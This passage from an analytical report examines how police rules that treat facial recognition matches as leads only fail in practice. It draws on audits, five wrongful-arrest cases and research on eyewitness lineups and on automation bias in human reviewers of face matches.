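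That is a serious lapse, because a supervisor's review can stop a weak match before it reaches a detective. But the supervisor checks only the match, not the rest of the case. A detective could arrest the wrong man after an approved match and a lineup, or find the suspect's fingerprints at the scene after an unreviewed match. So the 8,700 searches don't show how many arrests police made without independent evidence, and none of the findings in these accounts concerns the evidence detectives had when they made an arrest. The audit did include a letter describing the arrest of Trevis Williams, but it came from his lawyers at the Legal Aid Society, not from a review of arrest files.

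In its letter, *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), the Legal Aid Society asked the inspector general to investigate. In a statement the same month, the Legal Aid Society (2025) alleged that a unit in the Intelligence Division was producing matches after the Facial Identification Section had failed to, and was not documenting its searches properly. It also accused the city's fire department of running searches that NYPD policy would not allow. In one case, the fire department used Clearview AI and driver's licence photographs to identify a suspect in a misdemeanour at a protest. The Legal Aid Society represents defendants and is not neutral, but its complaint about the Intelligence Division fits what the inspector general reportedly found there a year later.

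Undocumented searches also make compliance harder to measure. An auditor who starts from the department's records will miss arrests that followed searches with no proper record, and these may be the arrests most worth checking. The NYPD also stopped tracking the accuracy of facial recognition in 2015 after finding that the error rate was too high, according to Amnesty International, which drew on more than 2,700 of the department's documents. If the NYPD never resumed tracking, its statement that it knows of no false arrest from a face match is weaker evidence that none occurred.

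The annual audits that Maryland requires have a similar gap, since their listed topics leave out the evidence behind arrests.

### The record that would give a true rate

The missing figure is a simple fraction:

$$\text{compliance rate} = \frac{\text{arrests after a match in which police already had independent evidence}}{\text{all arrests after a match}}$$

The newspaper's study found arrests in which police had evidence besides the match, but it doesn't give the total number of arrests that followed a match or the number made without other evidence. New York's figures count searches, most of which presumably never led to an arrest. To calculate the rate, a department would need to link each search to what happened next.

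| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every search, including those by other units or outside agencies | Arrests after unlogged searches would otherwise drop out of the denominator |
| Whether an examiner reported a lead | Shows how many people officers could have acted against |
| Each piece of evidence, with the date police obtained it | Separates what officers knew before the arrest from what they found afterwards |
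| Whether each piece depends on the match or the suspect's resemblance | Separates phone records or fingerprints from lineups and officers' own comparisons |
| The arrest, or the decision to drop the lead | Reveals cases in which the rule may have prevented an arrest |
| How the case ended | Allows a comparison of arrests with and without independent evidence |

The fourth entry would do much to settle the argument between police and their critics. Suppose a department made 80 arrests after a match. Officers had only the match in 4 arrests, the match and a lineup choice in 28, and independent evidence in 48. They complied with a sole-basis ban in 76 of the 80 arrests, or 95%, which a police chief could quote. But they had independent evidence in only 60%, which a civil liberties group could quote.

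Someone outside the department should decide what counts as independent evidence, because a detective judging her own case has a reason to be lenient. This need not be expensive, since a random sample of 200 arrests would usually put the estimate within about 7 percentage points of the true rate, and many departments will have made fewer than 200 such arrests.

Dropped leads are easy to overlook because they produce no arrest file, but they are where a lead-only rule has its most direct effect. If officers dropped few weak leads before a department adopted the rule and many afterwards, that would be some evidence that the rule changed their behaviour. A high compliance rate alone could just mean that the detectives were always thorough.

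Miami police logged their searches, and reporters have linked those searches to 186 arrests. Reading the case files might be enough to calculate how often police there arrest on a match without other evidence. When The Washington Post gave its findings to the state attorney's office, the office said it could not commit to reviewing all of the cases. The chief assistant state attorney wrote that it was "more important for us to work on a policy moving forward".

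## How does a wrong match become an arrest despite the rule?

Detectives in the known wrongful arrests usually had some evidence besides the match, and often it was enough to satisfy a ban on using a match as the sole basis for arrest. Officers break a lead-only rule in letter when they do what its wording forbids, such as arresting someone on a match alone. They can also break it in substance, by meeting the wording with evidence that doesn't really test whether the match is right. Most of the failures in the five investigations below were breaches in substance.

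### A witness who could not remember

In December 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform outside St. Louis. The Washington Post reconstructed the investigation from court records and body-camera footage. The detective, Matthew Shute, had poor video, and a brain injury had left Feldman remembering almost nothing. After months without progress, Shute ran a still through a database of more than 250,000 mugshots. The program's manual calls for a high-quality image, but the man in the still wore a hood and a surgical mask that hid part of his face. The software returned several people, and Shute pursued one of them, Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent tie to the crime scene and no history of violent offences.

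The city's policy called face search results "nonscientific" and warned that they "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". On an ordinary reading, Shute had not violated the policy so far. Taken literally, "any decision" would include the decision to put Gatlin in a lineup, but then nobody could follow up a match at all.

In August 2021, three officers took six photographs to Feldman's building. He told them he still remembered very little. He put Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointed to another man, saying, "I want to say it's him." The detectives didn't immediately accept this, and Feldman brought Gatlin's photograph back, unsure which of the two men was the attacker. Another detective, Matthew Welle, asked him to think about the attacker's complexion, hair and clothing. When Feldman mentioned a hat or stocking cap, Welle encouraged him to picture both men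 wearing one. Feldman picked Gatlin and looked up at Welle, who said "Okay!" and had him circle the photograph and sign it.

Police had no other evidence when they filed a complaint against Gatlin six days later. The complaint said only that he "has been identified". He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In February 2024, a judge watched the footage and threw out the identification, finding that Welle had suggested which photograph showed the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the case the next month.

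The officers followed the letter of the city's policy because they had a witness as well as a match. They did break accepted practice for running lineups, which is separate from that policy, but a judge only said so two and a half years later. In effect, they had only the match as evidence, because an officer who steers a witness towards the suspect will do so whether or not the suspect is guilty. When Gatlin's lawyer asked Shute in court whether he believed this was a reliable way to identify someone, Shute said he did not.

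A spokeswoman for St. Louis County police told the newspaper that the agency trains officers to gather "independent, corroborative evidence" and requires a supervisor to review such cases. If that standard applied in 2021, the arrest fell well short of it.

### A witness who was not there

In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed on behalf of Robert Williams, describes the investigation in detail. It is one side's version, although it quotes Detroit's police chief at the time calling the work "clearly sloppy".

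A detective sent a blurry still to the Michigan State Police in March 2019. An examiner there chose Williams from hundreds of candidates and later testified, according to The Washington Post, that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern". The photograph she chose came from an expired driving licence. The state also had a newer licence photograph of Williams, and its failure to come up as a likely match should have raised some doubt. The report sent to Detroit had "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD ONLY" highlighted in red and carried a warning that police needed to investigate further to develop probable cause.

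Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May. A salesperson had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Shinola didn't want to force its employees to appear in court, and Bussa failed to arrange a lineup with anyone who had been in the shop. He turned to Katherine Johnston, a security contractor who had only watched the video. She compared six photographs with a still she had brought. Officers had already told her about the match, and Bussa, who knew which man was the suspect, stayed in the room.

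Johnston took seven minutes to pick Williams. Kovera's *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (2023), written for Williams's legal team, notes that accurate witnesses tend to choose quickly. In the studies she reviewed, the cut-off that best separated accurate from inaccurate choices was at most 36 seconds.

Johnston was in effect repeating the examiner's work, after hearing that the software had found a match. In the corner-shop example, it was unclear whether a second comparison of the same two faces would make an arrest satisfy a sole-basis ban. But Johnston's comparison would easily satisfy the ban, because on paper it looked like a witness choosing from a lineup. Bussa wrote his warrant request the same day. According to the ACLU, he reported that Johnston had identified Williams but left out that she had not seen the theft, and he called the match a "hit". A supervisor from the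 timekeeping office, who had no investigative experience, approved the request. A prosecutor and a magistrate then authorised the warrant without seeing the video. Police arrested Williams in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

It is hard to say which rule Bussa broke. Detroit police had no facial recognition policy when the search took place. Their intelligence unit adopted one in April 2019 that classed a match as only a lead and required a second examiner to review it, but detectives outside the unit didn't have to follow it. The department adopted a broader policy that September, after the magistrate had approved the warrant but before the arrest. According to BridgeDetroit, a local news site, the new policy allowed searches only for violent crimes and home invasions, so it would have barred this search. Nobody applied it to the warrant that had already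 been approved. The only other rule was the printed warning, and Bussa arguably complied with its wording, because he did investigate further by arranging a lineup. But the lineup gave him only another opinion about the same blurry picture.

### Why a lookalike makes a lineup weak evidence

Both arrests depended on badly run lineups, but even a well-run lineup would have had a problem. Detectives usually suspect someone for a reason other than his face, such as a tip or a car seen near the crime. An innocent suspect found this way has no special reason to look like the culprit. A witness who is guessing is therefore about as likely to choose any of the five fillers, the people police include because they could not have committed the crime.

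After a face search, an innocent suspect can stand out in a photo lineup because the software chose him for his resemblance to the culprit, and nobody chose the fillers that way. In Williams's case, according to Kovera, detectives took the fillers from a stock of saved photographs. She explains that witnesses tend to choose the face that best fits their memory, if the fit is good enough. A lookalike will often fit well enough. "Of course they're going to pick him," Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told The Washington Post.

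The earlier lineup example gave each match a one-in-six chance of being right, but the problem remains if the match is as likely to be right as wrong. Suppose, as before, that witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 5% of the time. After a pick, the probability that the suspect is the culprit is:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.60}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.92$$

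Now suppose the innocent suspects are lookalikes, and witnesses pick them 50% of the time:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.60}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.50} \approx 0.55$$

The table gives the same calculation for 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects. It adds a lineup like Gatlin's, in which an officer steers nearly every witness to the suspect.

| Lineup | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Chance that a picked suspect is guilty |
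|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent suspects are ordinary | 60 | 5 | 92% |
| Innocent suspects are lookalikes | 60 | 50 | 55% |
| Officer steers the witness | 90 | 90 | 50% |

So a lookalike lineup moves the probability from 50% to 55%, and a steered one doesn't move it at all.

The 50% figure is a guess, and the true one must vary with the witness and the resemblance. But real witnesses often make mistakes. In field experiments cited by Kovera, they identified the right person 41.8% of the time when he was there, and picked innocent people at a rate of 35.8%. If all of those mistaken picks went to a lookalike, a pick would raise the chance that the police have the right person from even to about 54%. A lookalike probably wouldn't draw all of them, so this is close to a worst case.

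What officers tell a witness also affects whether the witness picks someone. Kovera describes an experiment in which researchers staged an act of vandalism during a lecture and then showed some of the audience a lineup without the vandal. When the instructions suggested that he was in the lineup, 78% picked somebody, compared with 33% when the instructions said he might not be. Officers eventually gave Johnston the proper instruction, but only after telling her about the match.

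Police could make the suspect stand out less by taking the fillers from the candidate list too. But one of those fillers might be the culprit, and if the witness picked him, detectives would treat the choice as a mistake. A safer approach is to require some evidence against the suspect before showing his photograph to anyone. In 2020, a panel of eyewitness researchers recommended this for all lineups, and Detroit has since adopted a version of it. Its police chief, James White, conceded in August 2023 that going straight from a match to a lineup can "taint the photo lineup".

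### Evidence that police did not wait for

Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, had plenty of evidence, unlike police in St. Louis and Detroit, who had little besides a bad picture. In January 2019, a man suspected of taking $39 worth of goods from a hotel handed officers a fake driving licence and fled. According to Reisman, a lawyer at the ACLU of New Jersey, the man left behind fingerprints on a glass door, a water bottle with his DNA, a shoe, and a receipt in an abandoned rental car.

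Police emailed a phone picture of the fake licence to an investigator in New York State, who altered it "a little to get the pixels clear" and searched it. The search produced one possible match, Nijeer Parks. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which cites testimony and documents from Parks's lawsuit, reports a similarity score of 594 on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The investigator later called this "not a very high number". A Woodbridge detective replied "that's him" within half an hour of receiving the match.

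An officer who had dealt with the suspect at the hotel then looked at Parks's photograph. The officer could have been a useful witness, but he already knew that the software had produced a match, and he saw only that one photograph, without photographs of other people that could have revealed a guess.

Two officers applied for warrants. One called the result a "high profile comparison", which the ACLU calls a made-up term, and stated that the two photographs showed "the same person". The other left out facial recognition. Neither mentioned the identification by the officer from the hotel. They applied before the fingerprint and DNA results were back. That evidence clearly pointed to another potential suspect, according to The Washington Post, which found no sign that he was ever charged. Parks went to the police station to clear his name and spent ten days in jail. According to the ACLU's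 brief, which cites his expert witness, police took no steps to check his alibi.

Woodbridge had no policy on facial recognition and gave its officers no training in it. Their only instruction was the warning on the search request form, which required further investigation to confirm a match through other information or evidence. The sergeant who filled in the form then gave the magistrate a match and his own comparison of the photographs. Of the five cases, this one comes closest to violating the wording of an instruction, though that instruction was a warning and not a binding rule.

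The rule wordings compared earlier, even the stricter ones, all concern evidence that supports the match. None of them tells officers to wait for evidence that might contradict it, such as fingerprints. Suppose the probability of guilt is 55% after the lookalike lineup, and the fingerprints then turn out to be somebody else's. If this would happen 10% of the time with a guilty suspect, because another guest might have touched the door, and 95% of the time with an innocent one, the probability of guilt falls to about 11%. Requiring independent evidence would probably have helped Parks indirectly, since the fingerprints were the obvious place to look for it.

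### The right man and the wrong event

The match to Jason Vernau, the Miami bank customer, was correct, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Vernau had cashed a genuine cheque for $1,500 at the same branch on the same day that someone else cashed a fraudulent one for $36,000. His lawyer told The Washington Post that police never checked his accounts or the time of the transaction.

Under a rule against arresting someone solely on a match, detectives could cite both the match, which gave them a name, and the bank's statement that the man in the clip was the fraudster. The bank's statement connected Vernau to the crime only through the clip, and nobody had checked that the clip showed the crime. It still looks stronger than a lineup identification because it didn't depend on anyone's judgement of a face.

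Some evidence that would satisfy a strict rule would have made Vernau look guiltier. Phone records, the strongest addition to the match in the corner-shop example, would have placed him at the right bank on the right day. A lineup could have done the same, because a teller might well have remembered him. Police needed to check what the man in the picture had done, by comparing the time on the video with the time of the fraudulent transaction. A rule that asks for independent evidence prevents this kind of arrest only if officers take it to mean evidence of the crime itself, and not just of who was there.

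### Differences that nobody checked

Porcha Woodruff's case is the most useful test of the rule because Detroit police had a policy by then and followed most of it. The fullest account is the *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2025), which ended her lawsuit.

In January 2023, a man reported that he had spent several hours with a woman whose companion then stole his car at gunpoint. The next day, a camera at a petrol station filmed the woman returning his phone. The detective, LaShauntia Oliver, requested a face search using a still in which a hat hid the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The search returned 73 candidates. An investigator chose Woodruff from among them, a colleague reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it. The court found no evidence of how the investigator had made that choice.

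On the day of the search, police also received a better lead. The victim said the woman was called Trinidad. Officers then arrested a man driving the stolen car and showed him a picture of her. He also called her Trinidad and said they were Facebook friends. Both men's accounts were independent of the search and suggested that she was someone other than Porcha Woodruff. The court's description of the investigation mentions no attempt to find Trinidad on Facebook.

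The next day, a different detective prepared a lineup with an eight-year-old photograph of Woodruff. The victim picked her and explained that he had spent hours with the woman. Oliver then read Woodruff's criminal record, which listed a tattoo on her upper right arm. Oliver had seen no tattoo in the video, but she didn't mention this in her warrant request, which a captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved.

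Officers arrested Woodruff on 16 February, when she was eight months pregnant. She would have been about 31 weeks pregnant on the day of the carjacking, but nobody had described the woman in the car as pregnant, and the woman on the video didn't look pregnant. Oliver realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff, but said she couldn't simply disregard a valid warrant. Woodruff spent 10 hours in jail, according to Michigan Public (2025).

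As in the corner-shop example, a lineup choice was enough to satisfy the 2019 policy, which banned arrests on a match alone and required further investigation, so it is hard to find a breach of its wording. The victim's lineup instructions included a similar safeguard. If he picked someone who turned out not to be involved, that person would not face charges "just because you selected them". Neither a match nor a witness's choice was supposed to be enough by itself. The police had both, and each counted as the extra support the other needed, even though both could come from the same resemblance.

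Police had still not meaningfully tested the match. Woodruff's lawyer argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her home would have settled the matter. After the magistrate signed the warrant, the arrest team received a file with her address, her business's Facebook page and more photographs. Police used this information to find her, though it might have raised doubts about the match.

### Are these just failures of ordinary police work?

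Detroit's police chief, James White, blamed the city's wrongful arrests on "human error" by officers who relied too heavily on the leads, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* reports that Detroit police called their own work on the Williams case "shoddy". On this view, the rule was sound, but detectives failed to follow it.

Some of the police errors behind these arrests, such as steering witnesses and failing to check alibis, are much older than face searches. The National Registry of Exonerations, cited by The Washington Post, lists 986 exonerations since 1989 that involved a mistaken witness. Vernau's arrest did not depend on a software error, and a detective who had got his name from the bank's records could have made the same mistake. Individual detectives also matter. The ACLU of Maryland notes that the same officer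 was responsible for the wrongful arrests of Williams and of Michael Oliver, another Detroit man. Oliver had tattoos covering his arms and the suspect did not, according to BridgeDetroit.

But ordinary carelessness doesn't explain how Gatlin, Williams and Parks became suspects. None of them had any known connection to the crime, and it's hard to see how a detective would have come across them without a face search. The search also makes the same carelessness more dangerous. Suppose a detective always arrests after a lineup pick without checking anything else. In the invented example, about 8% of her arrests would be mistaken if her suspects came from ordinary leads, and about 45% if they came from face searches.

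The chief's explanation fits Woodruff's case least well. Oliver missed things, especially the tattoo and the name Trinidad. But the victim was a real eyewitness who had spent hours with the culprit, and several other people reviewed the match or the warrant request. If that still counts as human error, a department should expect it from reasonably conscientious staff.

The chief's explanation doesn't justify the rule either. A lead-only rule lets a weak match reach a detective on the assumption that ordinary police work will show if the match is wrong. In four of these cases, the police work that followed made officers more confident in a wrong match, and in the fifth it failed to expose a mistake by the bank.

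## Can human reviewers catch a wrong match?

An examiner usually reviews a match before it reaches a detective. In the Williams case, the examiner chose the wrong man. Experiments suggest that such mistakes are common, even with good photographs. Reviewers reject many wrong faces but accept many others. Trained specialists do better than most reviewers.

Reviewers make mistakes for at least three reasons. Strangers' faces are hard to compare, the software finds people who look unusually alike, and its answer influences the reviewer. These problems need different remedies. For example, hiding the software's scores might reduce its influence, but it won't make two lookalikes easier to tell apart.

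### Comparing strangers' faces

People recognise their friends easily but are much worse at judging whether two photographs show the same stranger. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) summarises two standard tests of this ability. In one, 300 untrained people compared clear, front-facing photographs and got 89.9% of the pairs right. The photographs of the same person came from a single session, which made the task easier. In the other, the photographs were taken months apart and varied in pose and lighting. The 60 people who took that test averaged 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

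Checking faces for a living doesn't seem to make people much better at it. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared people with photographs on ID cards. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They were no more accurate than students, and experienced officers were no better than new ones.

Faces in security camera stills are even harder to match. Merino and colleagues showed 100 untrained people 320 pairs of photographs, each with one sharp image and one that the researchers had reduced to low resolution. They chose pairs that were difficult for a face recognition algorithm, then tested the algorithm on the same images. The table gives the results by the number of pixels between the pupils in the poorer image.

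| Pixels between the pupils | People's accuracy | People's certainty | Algorithm's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

The certainty figure counts a plain yes or no as 1, a "probably" as a half and "unsure" as 0. Accuracy nearly halved between the best and worst images, while certainty fell by less than nine points. (People could score below 50% because "unsure" apparently counted as a wrong answer.)

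The algorithm was much more accurate than people until the image became extremely poor. At 5 pixels, it wrongly matched about two-thirds of the pairs that showed different people. A reviewer would be most useful at that resolution, but the people in this experiment did worse than chance there.

### Lookalikes chosen by software

A candidate list makes the comparison harder, because the software fills it with lookalikes. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested reviewers on lists from software that the Australian Passport Office used to catch people applying under a second name. Participants saw an applicant's photograph and eight similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half the lists, the researchers had replaced the weakest candidate with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick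 out the applicant or decide that none matched.

The 48 untrained participants got 47.6% of the lists right. The 24 passport officers, who checked similar lists in their daily work, got 48.1%. Someone who always answered "none of them" would have scored 50% but caught no fraud.

Ageing was partly to blame, since the older photographs of adult applicants were taken almost ten years earlier on average. But people made about as many mistakes when the applicant wasn't on the list at all, and ageing can't explain those. The researchers suggested that the software's candidates were more convincing than the lookalikes in earlier studies, which had been picked by hand from much smaller collections.

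One result supports this. Participants did slightly better with non-Caucasian applicants (52.3%) than with Caucasian ones (48.1%), although most studies find that people of any race have more trouble with faces of other races. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had more Caucasian faces to search and may have found closer lookalikes among them. The researchers offered this only as a possible explanation, but it fits NIST's finding that wrong faces tend to score higher in larger databases.

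The experiment was in some ways easier than police work, because passport photographs are much better than most camera stills and a police list can contain dozens or hundreds of faces. But it was also harder, because a police examiner can usually take longer than 18 seconds.

### How the machine's answer shifts a judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) measured it with 376 volunteers, who judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label reading "same person" or "different people", supposedly the decision of a computer or another person. The researchers had assigned the labels without regard to whether they were correct.

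Volunteers who saw no labels mistook different people for the same person in 19% of the pairs that showed different people. The error rate was 25% when the pairs were labeled "same" and 17% when they were labeled "different". Whether the label came from a person or a computer made almost no difference, even though volunteers were more likely to say they distrusted other people than computers.

A label might distract people from the faces, or it might change how much resemblance they require before answering "same". Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well someone tells true matches from false ones. The criterion, *c*, measures how much resemblance they demand:

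$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

Here *H* is the share of true matches that people accept, *F* is the share of false matches they accept, and *z* converts each share to a position on the normal curve. With a "same" label, *H* was 72% and *F* was 25%, giving a sensitivity of 1.24 and a criterion of 0.05. With a "different" label, *H* was 66% and *F* was 17%, giving a sensitivity of 1.38 and a criterion of 0.27. The difference in sensitivity was within the margin of error, but the difference in the criterion was not. People could tell the faces apart about as well with either label, but they accepted a weaker resemblance as a match when the label was "same".

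An examiner with a candidate list sees no such label, but every face is there because the software rated it as similar.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged 78 pairs of faces, then saw a simulated system's answers and could change their own. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its advice raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have done better by accepting every answer it gave.

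The system was wrong on six pairs, which gave 774 judgements across all participants. In 138 of these (18%), participants gave up a correct answer to agree with the system. They did so 33% of the time when their first answer was a guess and 7% of the time when they had felt certain. This may overstate the problem for police, because participants couldn't look at the faces again once the advice appeared. But a poor image also leaves an examiner guessing. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that software sways people more when faces are masked, as the face was in the still that led police to Christopher Gatlin.

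Information about the candidates may mislead reviewers more than the software's scores do. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), Stewart and Kukucka gave 149 members of the public two simulated searches, each with three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the culprit, but they were no more likely to identify him than the others. Each candidate received about a third of the identifications.

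In the other search, the researchers randomly assigned each man a short note. One note described convictions for similar crimes, another stated that the man was in prison at the time of the crime, and the third mentioned service in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who identified someone, 51% chose the man with the convictions, compared with the 33% expected from an even split. The two searches used different faces, with white men in one and Black men in the other, so comparing them can't show whether notes generally sway people more than scores do. Most participants also failed the attention check, which may have weakened the effects.

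Police can easily give examiners this kind of information. Everyone in a database of arrest photographs has an arrest record, and New York's procedure includes a background investigation of the candidate before a supervisor approves the match. The Dutch rule that examiners should know nothing about the background of the case therefore looks sensible, if it also covers the candidates' records.

Fingerprint examiners also review ranked lists from a computer, and they can be very accurate. CSAFE (2025), a forensic science centre based at Iowa State University, describes a study in which they made no false identifications. But Dror and colleagues found in 2012 that the ranking affected examiners. The researchers changed the position of the true match in 3,680 lists and put these into the normal casework of 23 examiners. The examiners were more likely to make a false identification near the top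 of the list, even when the right print was further down. They also spent more time on the top print, as Stewart and Kukucka note. The computer's scores did not affect them in this way.

### Do trained examiners do better?

The best evidence for human review comes from specialists. White and colleagues also gave their candidate lists to seven facial examiners, who investigate suspected passport fraud and include people who testify in court. The examiners got 69.1% of the lists right, 21 percentage points more than the other passport staff. This is a large effect, with the averages more than one standard deviation apart (Cohen's *d* = 1.13). The examiners missed the applicant about as often as everyone else did, but they less often chose the wrong person, which is the mistake that can lead to a wrongful arrest. However, seven people is a small sample, and they still got about three lists in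 ten wrong.

It isn't clear what made them better. Among both the examiners and the other staff, people with more years in the job were no more accurate. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, cite an analysis of 12 published studies in which facial reviewers' training brought no overall improvement and, in half of the studies, made them less accurate. Feedback seems more promising. White and colleagues cite experiments in which people improved after learning whether their answers were right, but an examiner in a police unit may never find that out.

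Choosing reviewers for their ability might do more than training them. Scores among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that people who did well with the software's help tended to be those who already did well without it. But a single test may not be enough to identify good reviewers. Curley and colleagues describe a study of 30 police officers whom earlier screening had classed as exceptionally good with faces. Only three were consistently more accurate across three difficult tests.

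Being good at recognising faces doesn't seem to protect people from bias either. Curley and colleagues showed 195 people short clips of someone walking down a corridor, then a face to compare with that person from memory. Before some of the decisions, they told participants what someone with exceptional face-recognition ability had supposedly concluded. Participants who were better at recognising faces were not noticeably less affected by this. However, only one of them met the usual standard for exceptional ability, so the study is weak evidence about the very best reviewers.

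Expert reviewers also need usable images. In an earlier experiment that Merino and colleagues describe, 17 forensic experts judged 94% to 99% of pairs correctly with good images, but only 45% to 54% with the worst images. An agency could keep such images from reaching its examiners by refusing to search them.

Many people who run face searches are not specialists. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that untrained users at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Only 5% of the FBI agents who used the technology had completed formal training.

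### Hiding scores and shuffling candidates

If the software's similarity percentages sway reviewers, one remedy is to hide them. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, tried this with a copy of the software that Italian police use, which returns 50 candidates with a percentage for each. In the experiment, 180 novices studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it in a list. Some saw the percentages, some saw them but were told to ignore them, and some didn't see them. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups.

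The layout had a clearer effect. When the right face was missing, people wrongly picked someone 28% of the time if they viewed several faces together, and about 40% of the time if they viewed the faces one at a time or in a column of four. This casts doubt on Stewart and Kukucka's suggestion, based on eyewitness lineup research, that examiners should view candidates one at a time. Advice for witnesses may not suit examiners, because a witness relies on memory while an examiner can keep looking at the probe image.

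Hiding the percentages may still help in some layouts. Among people who viewed the faces one at a time, the rate of wrong picks was 24% without percentages, 44% with them, and 52% with both the percentages and an instruction to ignore them. Each group had only 20 people, and the pattern was not statistically significant, so it could be chance. If it holds up, telling examiners to ignore the percentages would increase wrong picks.

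Whether the software gives a score or a verdict may affect how reviewers judge a match. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, 2024) found that people were equally accurate with either, but those who saw only a verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

The fingerprint results give a good reason to shuffle candidates too, since examiners can't favour the top of a list that has no meaningful order. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, report that Dutch police were considering both shuffling and hiding scores for fingerprints, but wanted more research first. Shuffling would probably have limited benefit for faces, because the lookalikes stay on the list. White and colleagues had already shuffled the passport lists, and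 reviewers still got half of them wrong.

### A second reviewer who works blind

Many police forces have a second examiner check the first one's choice. Howard and colleagues' results suggest that knowing the first examiner's decision will influence the second examiner, since a label from a person swayed volunteers as much as one from a computer.

The study's figures also give a rough idea of how much each kind of review helps. Take the earlier example of 300 matches, of which 50 are right and 250 are wrong. Suppose reviewers accept 70% of the right matches and 19% of the wrong ones, as the volunteers without labels did. They would accept 35 right matches and about 48 wrong ones. If they know that someone else has already answered "same", the rates rise to 72% and 25%, so they would accept 36 right matches and about 63 wrong ones.

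| Review | True matches left | False matches left | Chance that a remaining match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 250 | 17% |
| One reviewer | 35 | 48 | 42% |
| Two reviewers, the second knowing the first answer | 25 | 12 | 68% |
| Two reviewers, the second working blind | 25 | 9 | 73% |

A match that passes review by even an untrained person is more than twice as likely to be right as an unreviewed one, which is a strong argument for having some review. But reviewers also reject true matches, and two reviewers together reject half of them.

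The rows with two reviewers are too optimistic because their figures hold only if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. A lookalike who fools one examiner will often fool the next. If both reviewers always made the same mistakes, adding the second would leave the chance at 42%. In Porcha Woodruff's case, an investigator, a colleague and a manager all approved the wrong match.

### Combining human and machine judgements

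A reviewer who never sees the software's scores also loses useful information, since the algorithm in Merino and colleagues' experiment was far better than people at every resolution except the lowest. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which a formula that combined separate judgements from people and algorithms was more accurate than either alone. This works only if the person decides before seeing the machine's answer.

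Stewart and Kukucka propose that the examiner record a decision without the scores, then see them and be free to revise it, noting any change. An auditor could then tell whether the examiner recognised a face or went along with the software. Police don't appear to combine judgements by formula. Merino and colleagues found no evidence that anyone does.

Laboratory experiments can't establish how often examiners are wrong in real cases. To help measure this, Stewart and Kukucka suggest that candidate lists include people who could not have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who died before it happened. If an examiner chose one of them, the supervisor would know at once that the match was wrong. White and colleagues suggest also planting known matches, to measure how often examiners miss the right person.

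## What did the Detroit settlement change, and did it work?

Detroit comes closer than any other city to a before-and-after test of a lead-only rule. Its police had a general rule from 2019, and since June 2024 they have had a much stricter one that a federal court can enforce. They ran 102 face searches in 2023 and nine in 2025. It is less clear that the stricter rule caused the drop, or that officers now handle matches more carefully.

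### An arrest that complied with the old policy

The 2019 policy already contained most of what other departments promise. According to BridgeDetroit, a match was only a lead and could never be the sole basis for an arrest, a supervisor had to approve each one, and officers who broke the rules could lose their jobs. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, while that policy was in effect.

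Police chief James White explained her case that August to the Detroit Board of Police Commissioners, the city's civilian oversight board (*Approved Minutes*, 2023). He called the detective work shoddy and the arrest inexcusable. But he went through the search step by step, described the request, the still image and the peer review as appropriate, and said he had "no reason to conclude" that anyone had violated the facial recognition policy. He did identify breaches of other policies, including the one on lineups.

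The department's routine reporting could not have revealed the mistake because it covers searches but not what detectives do next. Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2023) for late June lists 69 searches so far that year and none that violated policy. That may well be right, since White found nothing wrong with the search that led to Woodruff. White told the board that he learned of the arrest only because Woodruff sued.

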